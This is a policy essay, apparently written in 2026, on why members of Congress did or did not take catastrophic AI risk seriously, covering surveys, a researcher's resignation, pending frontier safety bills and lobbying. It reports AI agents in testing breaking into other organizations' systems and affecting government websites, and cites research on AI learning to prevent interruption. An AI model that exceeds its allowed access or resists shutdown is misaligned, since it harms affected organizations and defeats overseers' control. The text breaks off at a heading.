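Research on people's willingness to use AI can look like evidence that people who know AI fear it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used data from several countries and six further studies to show that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. Four other surveys by the same team showed that most people expect the opposite. Literacy here means objective knowledge about AI, and receptivity means interest in having AI do tasks, according to ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, a summary for the advertising industry.

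This is because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. A machine-written poem may awe them, while someone who knows that the machine is predicting one token after another may be less impressed. Longoni and her co-authors found that the pattern depended on whether people thought the task required distinctly human qualities. A person who knows nothing about AI has less reason to be amazed when it sorts a spreadsheet than when it writes a poem.

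Tully and colleagues also found that differences in how much people feared AI's effect on humanity did not explain why people who knew more about AI were less keen to use it.

This makes sense, because refusing to use AI and fearing a catastrophe can have opposite causes. A lawyer may refuse to let a chatbot write her briefs because it makes up cases, and may conclude that it is nowhere near capable enough to threaten anyone. Someone who fears superintelligence may use AI all day because it is so capable. Foster has used coding assistants for years, and Ted Lieu had an agent pitch an article for him. A survey that measured only willingness to use AI would probably classify both men as enthusiasts.

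### Officials and their staff

Surveys of Congress itself have mostly asked about using or regulating AI. Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff members, including people in Congress, and found that AI informed the views of 27 percent of them, up from 17 percent a year earlier. According to Hawkins's *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), this puts AI on a par with experts and web searches. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of the aides surveyed wanted a mixture of state and federal rules. Neither result shows whether people who work in Congress expect a catastrophe.

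The best study of elected officials, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who expected AI to have a bad effect overall by 2100 rose from 35 to 55 percent, and support for regulating it rose from 56 to 74 percent. Few of these officials can have learned how to build a language model in a year, but almost all of them had probably heard what one could do. This fits the idea that visible progress causes concern, although the study can't rule out other influences in the same period.

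Officials held strong views about AI even though 52 percent said they didn't know enough to make decisions about it and only 30 percent said they did. Their worry didn't consistently rise or fall with education. Better-educated officials were more worried about surveillance, less worried that AI would make a war between great powers more likely, and more hopeful about innovation.

These results apply only partly to Congress. Most of the local officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, whereas members of Congress are under pressure from staff, hearings and lobbyists to form an opinion. The officials also answered three years before the incidents of 2026. The most useful result for understanding Congress is probably that politicians' views on AI can change a great deal in a year without technical training.

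National security professionals are closer to the people members of Congress hear from in Washington. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a survey of 111 of them, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). The institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Concern was also common, even though many respondents had made their careers in government and the armed forces.

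The survey in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured concern by comparing each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk that person would accept. For a majority, the estimate was at or above the limit. Someone who expects a 1 percent risk and would accept none counts the same as someone who expects 50 percent and would accept 20. Two senators could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to be alarmed, because one tolerates more risk.

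The respondents may know a lot about how complicated systems fail. In a foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write that the Pentagon learned from its early experience with AI that algorithms fail where data is poor, testing falls short and the stakes are highest. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and people who were already worried may have been more willing to answer it.

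### Does knowledge divide the parties?

More knowledge can also polarize people. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues published *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, a study of about 1,500 American adults. People with an egalitarian outlook tended to see climate change as a serious danger, and people with an individualistic and hierarchical outlook tended not to. These outlooks roughly follow the political divide. The gap between the two groups was wider among people who scored higher on science and mathematics. On average, high scorers were not more worried than low scorers.

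Kahan's explanation is that people use their skills to defend what their own side believes. One voter's opinion about the climate doesn't affect the climate, but that voter can suffer a lot for disagreeing with all of their friends. Legislators face more pressure because they can also lose a primary.

If views on AI followed the same pattern, technical training would make Democrats more worried about catastrophe and Republicans less worried. The January list fits that prediction, but the safety caucus doesn't, because Republicans with technical training were more likely to join it than other Republicans were. Both comparisons depend on only a few people.

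Kahan's effect depends on the parties already disagreeing about an issue, and they may not yet disagree about catastrophic AI risk. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but differed much more over policy. The gap on regulation narrowed between 2022 and 2023, as support for regulating AI rose from 43 percent to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 percent to 84 percent among Democrats.

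That could change. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that the parties cooperated easily while AI was new and not clearly associated with either of them, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Cooperation became harder as AI got tied to existing partisan disputes and as proposals moved from studying the technology to restricting it. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, so the case studies are better evidence.

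By early 2026, voters had given members of Congress little reason to split by party on AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey that winter, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

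## What made dozens of members speak up in September 2026?

Within about a week in September 2026, dozens more members of Congress began talking about catastrophic AI risk. Technical training may help explain who worried early, but it can't explain this sudden jump, because members' education hardly changed in that time. The order of events helps to separate the likelier causes: a researcher's warning, that summer's security incidents, statements by the heads of AI companies, the coming election, and public opinion.

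### From a resignation to a recess

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computer systems. On August 10, some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson for hearings and demanded an explanation from the companies, with 29 writing to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

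The larger reaction began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

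People still working at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could come "in the next few years".

Members of Congress responded the next day. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI and the country's future. Ro Khanna proposed his federal agency for AI. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were promoting her testing bill, and Klobuchar said it was clear that "we need to act now and not wait". Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China about safety rules and testing. Josh Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee, notified OpenAI's Sam Altman that the subcommittee was investigating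 the Hugging Face break-in, Hindustan Times reported.

On September 11, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was collecting signatures for a letter to Johnson. He wanted the House to return immediately and stay in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". By then he had three cosigners: George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes a passage in which they imagine their children reading a history, probably written by AI agents, called "Why Congress Slept".

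The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, agreed within hours. According to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or do much damage. Now he feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that he promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

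Don Beyer and his nine cosigners, including three Republicans, addressed their September 15 letter to both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries. Their main evidence was the summer's incidents. They cited an independent review of OpenAI's agents, pointed to similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot", according to MeriTalk. They also noted that OpenAI did not notice what its own model had done for about a week, FedScoop reported.

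By September 16, Liccardo's list had grown from four names to 107, all House Democrats, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). That was half of the party's House members. Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead, and the House left until after the election.

### Who was new to the subject?

These main responses came from 16 members: Luna, Khanna, Cruz, Klobuchar, the first four signers of Liccardo's letter and the ten signers of Beyer's (two people signed both). At least nine of the 16 had already worked on AI. Beyer, Lieu, Jay Obernolte, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee had served on the AI Task Force, and Trahan had written the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte. Khanna had questioned AI witnesses at the China committee's 2025 hearing, and Cruz chaired the committee that received Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. In June, Liccardo's office had released a letter in which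 members of both parties asked what evidence and standards the government's export controls on frontier models were based on.

Of those nine, only Lieu and Obernolte are technically trained. Some of the other seven had probably worked on AI too, since Klobuchar was already drafting her bill, so few of these leaders were new to the issue.

Newcomers are easier to find among the 107 signers. Only nine House Democrats have technical training, so at least 98 of the signers don't. At least 78 of the signers had not signed the August letter to OpenAI, though some of them may already have cared about the subject. Signing was also easy, because seven weeks before an election a Democrat risks little by accusing a Republican Speaker of going on vacation during an emergency.

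The Republicans who spoke up are more informative because they had less to gain. Luna's demand for a special session put her at odds with her own Speaker. Mike Lawler of New York joined Josh Gottheimer at a press conference to promote a bill on "rogue" AI agents. The bill would have a federal standards agency work out how organizations can identify every agent on their networks, watch what it does and cut it off. Neither Luna nor Lawler was on the January list of members who took AGI seriously.

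Members with training, or with years of work on AI, contributed differently, by having bills ready. Liccardo and his cosigners pointed to the kill switch bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran and to the FRONTIER Act, and asked for debate and amendments rather than proposing a new policy. "We have legislative proposals ready," Trahan told reporters. So a member who had never thought about AI before September 8 could, a few days later, endorse a bill that a computer science graduate had introduced in July.

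But technical experience didn't make everyone more alarmed. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, was a research scientist at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences and founded an online calendar company. He knows far more about software than most of the 107 Democrats who wanted to cancel the recess, but he saw "a false sense of urgency", according to *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026).

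### What the skeptics argued

Downing, a skeptic, asked why executives who predicted doom didn't stop development at their own companies, and suspected that "there's something else going on there". The usual answer is that a company that stops alone will lose its place to a less careful rival. Coxon, the whistleblower, also distrusted that answer. He said Anthropic understood the danger but felt it had to race in case someone worse won, which he called a "hubristic gamble". Both men held the companies responsible for their own choices, but they disagreed about how much danger those choices created.

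Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican and former federal prosecutor, suspected that large companies wanted rules in order to suppress smaller competitors. That happens in other industries, but it is a weaker objection to the FRONTIER Act, which would put its heaviest duties on about five of the largest developers.

Speaker Johnson told CNN on September 13 that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race to China, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology. According to Common Dreams, he insisted on a partnership with AI companies. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, thought AI was too complex for Congress to act on before the end of the year.

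Johnson was right to be wary of a law written in a panic. When he spoke, the House had four working days left before the election, and few members could have explained what a frontier model was. But the main bills were almost two months old, and Obernolte, who knew the subject as well as anyone in the House, wanted to act soon. Deferring to the industry also made less sense as a reason for delay, because the heads of three leading AI companies had said the day before the interview that development should slow down.

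His worry about China is harder to dismiss. Amodei shares part of it, since he wrote that refusing to build AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Khanna asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American labs in slowing down, and none replied by his September 22 deadline, according to Prokerala's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Khanna thought their silence strengthened the case for a binding treaty between the American and Chinese governments, but Johnson could reasonably have seen it as a sign that American companies would slow down alone.

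President Trump went further than Johnson. On September 14 he called the idea that AI threatened humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also made the better argument that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. The Commerce Department's order in June, which led to two Anthropic models going offline, shows that existing powers can be strong. But officials have to be willing to use them, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax may not be willing. Obernolte charitably interpreted the post as a warning against excessive regulation. He may be right, since Trump had earlier said he favored kill switches.

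Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cast doubt on Coxon himself by sharing posts about whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes and warn that AI could destroy civilization. Hindustan Times noted that some of these groups have ties to people at Anthropic. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

The question was legitimate, since a planned campaign would mean the public reaction was less spontaneous than it seemed. But there are two reasons not to give it much weight. First, Coxon gave up his equity when he left, Solender reported, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the resignation may have been very expensive for him. Second, a coordinated warning can still be accurate, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of who promoted Coxon's posts. Cruz seems to have treated coordination and accuracy as separate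 matters, because he called AI scary on television the same week.

The anonymous senior Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong objected to the prediction itself. Coxon had claimed both that people at the leading companies believe AI could kill everyone and that the danger is real. Hubinger and Marks confirmed the first claim, but a researcher's resignation is much weaker evidence for the second. The Democrat could be right to reject the second claim and still have good reason to find the first disturbing. Even this lawmaker said that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI.

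### Which explanation fits the timing?

Coxon's warning is the explanation that fits best. The first wave of proposals came the day after he resigned, while the House was still away. But earlier warnings from other insiders had had little effect. Jon Benton had left Anthropic about a week before Coxon did, complaining that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the government to help control the pace of automated AI development. Bernie Sanders cited the petition in August, when he asked three companies to pause, but few of his colleagues followed.

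Coxon probably succeeded because he put the danger in plain words, huge numbers of people read them, and colleagues with jobs to lose agreed with him in public. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, said that most politicians had never heard from a researcher. That seems a little exaggerated after years of hearings and briefings, but the speakers at those were often executives or lobbyists. Members also had to seek them out or sit through a hearing, whereas Coxon's warning was all over social media in September.

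The incidents alone had a smaller effect, prompting letters from a few dozen Democrats in August, mostly about what had gone wrong at two companies. But they probably made members more willing to believe Coxon. In 2025, claims that AI might escape human control rested mostly on experiments and theory, but by mid-September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed something like that happening. Coxon wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements to slow down more viable. Beyer's statement cited both the cyberattacks and the "growing warnings from leaders and researchers". Nobody can know how Congress would have reacted to the same resignation without the break-ins.

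The company heads spoke too late to have started the reaction, though they may have enlarged it. Liccardo's letter gained 103 signatures in the five days around Amodei's essay. The essay may not be the reason, because letters normally gain names as they circulate, and in those same days Trump and Johnson rejected new rules and the House returned to Washington. Anthropic had called for a slowdown in early June, and Altman had suggested in late July that developers might need one, but neither statement prompted dozens of members to speak up. The industry's support was useful to politicians mainly as an argument for regulation. Before the essay appeared, Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, was already saying, "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated."

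The election date had been fixed for years, so the election can't explain why members spoke up on September 9 in particular. It probably explains why so many Democrats attacked the recess, and why several talked about what they would do in 2027. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. The election alone doesn't easily explain the actions of Luna, Lawler and the three Republicans who signed Beyer's letter, although Republicans in close races may also have wanted to look responsive.

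Public opinion made it safe for members to speak up, but it had changed too slowly to explain why dozens started that week. By the previous winter, most Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so members who had stayed silent could have taken a popular position at least six months earlier.

From this evidence, I think Coxon prompted members to speak up when they did, the incidents made him credible, and the election accounted for much of the number of signatures.

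### Did the attention last?

Congressional attention to the subject continued after the House went home. On September 23 a congressional hearing examined whether the United States and China could reach a binding agreement on catastrophic AI risks. A week later Khanna asked the Chinese companies whether they planned to build superintelligence and whether they could shut it off. He also asked the director of national intelligence to assess how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, and how well Chinese leaders understood the danger.

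By late October, much of the alarm had turned into irritation with the people who raised it. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers were tired of executives who promised prosperity and predicted doom, sometimes in the same appearance. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

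Anthropic had also damaged its standing with the administration. When Amodei met Trump in late September, he did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on October 8, and one official accused it of "hiding the ball". Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

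Democrats were also irritated but drew a different conclusion. Khanna said billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe, and Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign on the industry's political money, data centers, and protection for workers and children. Members can take these positions without expecting superintelligence, so some of October's attention was about the companies' power more than about losing control of AI.

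If the election had been the main cause, interest should have fallen after November 3. It did not disappear, since the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus started about two weeks later and Sanders was still raising the alarm in December. But at least six of the ten signers of Beyer's letter were among the caucus's founders, and all six had worked on AI before Coxon resigned. Their role in the caucus shows only that members already working on AI stayed interested.

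It is less clear whether the newcomers kept up their interest. The November count of 162 members who took catastrophic risk seriously doesn't show this, because a member who posted one alarmed message in September could still have a good grade in November. On September 14, Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI for every senator and said that warning bells were ringing "louder than they ever have", The Straits Times reported. But when he sought the post of majority leader that autumn, his promises were mainly about other subjects.

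## Why does Congress lag behind the experts, and what has concern produced?

Researchers have warned about advanced AI for more than a decade, but by early December 2026 no federal law set safety rules for frontier models. Members' lack of technical knowledge explains some of the delay, but party leaders' control of the calendar and a long dispute over state AI laws probably explain more.

### How long is the lag?

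The length of the lag depends on the danger and on which warning it is measured from. A fair starting point is when experts described a specific danger from systems that existed or seemed within reach. Measuring from 1951, when Alan Turing suggested that machines would eventually take control, would be unfair to Congress, which had little reason to hold hearings about it then.

| Danger | Experts' warning | Response in Congress | Gap | Binding federal rules |
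|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of superhuman AI | May 2014 | Senate hearing, May 2023 | 9 years | None |
| AI that resists being switched off | June 2016 | Kill switch bill, July 2026 | 10 years | None |
| AI that helps make chemical or biological weapons | March 2022 | Senate bill and hearing, July 2023 | 16 months | None |
| Deepfakes | February 2018 | Senate bill, December 2018 | 10 months | May 2025 |

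These are prominent warnings and responses, and an obscure earlier bill or hearing would shorten some of the gaps.

In 2014 Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists wrote in a newspaper that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. When Sam Altman testified before the Senate in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by discussing jobs.

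In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford warned that a system that earns less reward whenever someone interrupts it may learn to prevent interruptions. They also worked out how to train some systems without teaching them to do this. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill switch bill came ten years later, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran had probably been working on it for some time, since few offices can write such a bill in two days.

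Congress responded faster to the danger that AI could help people make weapons. In March 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported that they had changed a program designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it looked for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. By July 2023 two senators had proposed a bill requiring the health department to assess such risks, and Dario Amodei was warning a Senate panel about biological attacks.

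Congress can introduce a bill or hold a hearing within a year or so of a concrete warning, but passing a law takes much longer, even when almost everyone agrees. Sexual deepfakes had real victims and hardly any defenders, and the House voted 409 to 2 for the law that made websites remove them. That vote came more than seven years after legal scholars warned about the problem.

### The forums of 2023 and the quiet after them

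Congress paid unusual attention to AI in 2023. That spring, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman testified in May, and Russell, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio testified in July. From September to December, Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums for senators, including one on "doomsday scenarios". Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first forum. Josh Hawley compared it to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

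The forums put extinction risk on the Senate's agenda within about seven months of the statement. But they led to a 2024 plan for spending and research rather than safety rules, and interest faded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the period when OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful models with a later one, when the federal government fought state rules and international summits turned to investment.

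When Congress returned to AI in 2025, its first big fight was over a proposal to prevent regulation. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. The bill had passed by one vote, so hers would have defeated it.

The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, then tried to save the moratorium by making it a condition of broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The China committee had held its hearing on AI the week before, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill that September.

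The White House took longer to change its approach. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Until then, officials had dismissed national security worries about AI for months and had mostly tried to override state safety laws.

### Is the problem a lack of expertise?

Congress once had its own technology experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for both parties. The office published about 750 reports before a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, which saved roughly $20 million a year.

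Without such an office, members rely more on whoever offers to teach them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writes that he is "far from an expert" but has spent four years learning about AI from researchers, workers and companies, many of them in California, which he represents. He has heard about the "existential threat to humankind" for years. He doubts that everyone in Congress has done the same. A senator from a state without AI companies would have to work harder to hear these warnings, which an office like the old one could have brought to every senator.

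But Congress doesn't always act on good advice. The office published a report in 1991 on how the United States could reduce its greenhouse gas emissions, but Congress passed no major law to do so until 2022. The office also had a reputation for taking too long, and a two-year study of AI would have been out of date when it appeared. Congress still gets technical analysis from the Government Accountability Office, which set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

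The best evidence that a lack of experts doesn't explain Congress's delay comes from the states. State legislators usually have smaller staffs than members of Congress, but California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier safety laws before Congress did. The Illinois House approved its law unanimously in 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The law requires outside audits of the largest developers. These states did have an advantage, because Democrats controlled all three governments and didn't have to bargain with a president from the other party.

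Fellowships also bring technical knowledge into Congress. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service began doing so more recently. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying for Horizon's AI fellows. Critics feared the fellows would steer members toward focusing on remote catastrophes and adopting rules that suited a few leading companies. Later that year, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund another group of AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society.

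Members have good reason to care who pays for advice, but these two groups of funders don't want the same laws. The fellows' effect is also hard to measure, because an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably interested in AI already and would introduce more AI bills than other offices even if the fellow did nothing.

### Do experts disagree too much?

Members can easily find a respected expert to support inaction. In July 2023, Bengio warned one Senate panel about losing control of AI. Two months later, another panel heard from Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of extinction are absurd. LeCun had shared computing's highest award with Bengio for their work on neural networks. A senator who knew little about the subject could reasonably have decided to wait until the two agreed.

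That helps explain why few members wanted to ban superintelligence, but not the lack of milder rules. Sam Liccardo said in September 2026 that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the Illinois law. People can want a company to report that its model broke into another company's computers whether they expect superintelligence in 2028 or never.

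### Leaders, committees and the calendar

A crowded calendar can delay even popular bills. In early September 2026, while OpenAI was dealing with another newly revealed incident, the Senate was still on its August recess, which ran until September 14 (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

Committees add to the delay. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it, so they split it into separate bills. By mid-September, 11 of those bills had cleared the Science Committee and none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

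Party leaders, like the committees, were an obstacle. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and that Republican leaders were skeptical too. So leaders of both parties could expect to gain from waiting, whatever they thought of the danger.

The Senate moved no faster. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A month later, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill but seemed far from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. They also reported that Brett Guthrie now supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". As chairman of the House Energy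 and Commerce Committee, he could have brought a kill switch bill to a committee vote.

### Lobbying and election spending

Much of the industry has lobbied for one national standard in place of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions.

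Both sides have political funding. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps to fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* noted that Meta created two committees for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safety rules, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the related political committee, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

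The industry has lost some important fights, so money can't be the whole explanation. Ninety-nine senators voted to drop the moratorium. The Illinois House passed its law unanimously despite opposition from a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Connecticut's governor signed an AI law that the trade association had asked him to veto.

Lobbyists have an easier job in Congress, though, because they only have to stop a bill once. If a bill has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five stages, such as the committees, both chambers and the president, its overall chance is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. If lobbying reduces the chance at each stage to 70 percent, the overall chance falls to about 17 percent. Modest influence at each stage can therefore roughly halve a bill's chances without any obvious victory for lobbyists.

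The companies' positions aren't always consistent. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. On November 30, Amodei published an outline for a much stricter law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the law would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Greg Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

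### What voters wanted

Before 2025, few voters considered AI when voting, so they gave Congress little reason to hurry. By 2026, they wanted more regulation than Congress had passed. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In another poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, AP reported.

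The midterms showed that some people also vote on the subject. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would count the same as one who feared extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. A member could satisfy voters angry about electricity bills without ever mentioning frontier models.

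### Would better-informed members close the gap?

Ted Cruz encountered the subject earlier than most of his colleagues. In November 2016 he chaired one of the first Senate hearings on AI, where a co-founder of OpenAI testified. Nearly nine years later his committee tried to block state regulation of AI for a decade. He may have learned a great deal in between and still concluded that regulation was the bigger danger, because knowing about a technology doesn't determine how much someone values speed, safety or states' rights.

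Obernolte's case is harder to reconcile with the idea that knowledge is enough. He has the most relevant degree in the House and now accepts that Congress should act, but by December he had not joined Trahan's revised version of their bill, although she said they were still talking. Unlike the original, her version would let states add their own frontier safety rules. That change probably has more to do with his absence than any disagreement about how AI works.

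Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee a well-designed bill either. As introduced, Lieu's kill switch bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during such a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill's reporting rules and shutdown power might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

Better-informed members would probably notice dangers sooner and rely less on lobbyists. That would shorten the time between a warning and a first bill, which is already fairly short for specific dangers, but it would do less to shorten the years between a bill and a law.

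### What exists instead of a law

The executive branch has done more than Congress, mostly through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. In September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord that relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

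A cautious company may follow the accord in full, but a reckless company or a future president can leave it. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in December that the heads of technology companies can't be trusted to police themselves, and cited Jensen Huang of Nvidia as an example.

### Three bills

Three proposals for a frontier safety law were under discussion in the first week of December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

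| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Technical training | None | None | Beyer has studied machine learning |
| Committees | Energy and Commerce | Judiciary and others | Armed Services, Ways and Means, Appropriations |
| Stage | Revision announced November 19 | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
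| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Must meet government standards |

Only one of the sponsors, Beyer, has any formal training in AI, so their backgrounds don't fit the idea that technical training produces the strictest bills. Schiff is a lawyer and former prosecutor, Jacobs studied politics and international relations, and Maloy is a lawyer who used to work in soil conservation.

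These members' committee seats may matter more than their degrees. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, the main House committee for this kind of bill, and can argue for her bill there. None of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors sits on it, so they will need its chair's help. Beyer said they were coordinating with the responsible committees (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

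#### Trahan's FRONTIER Act

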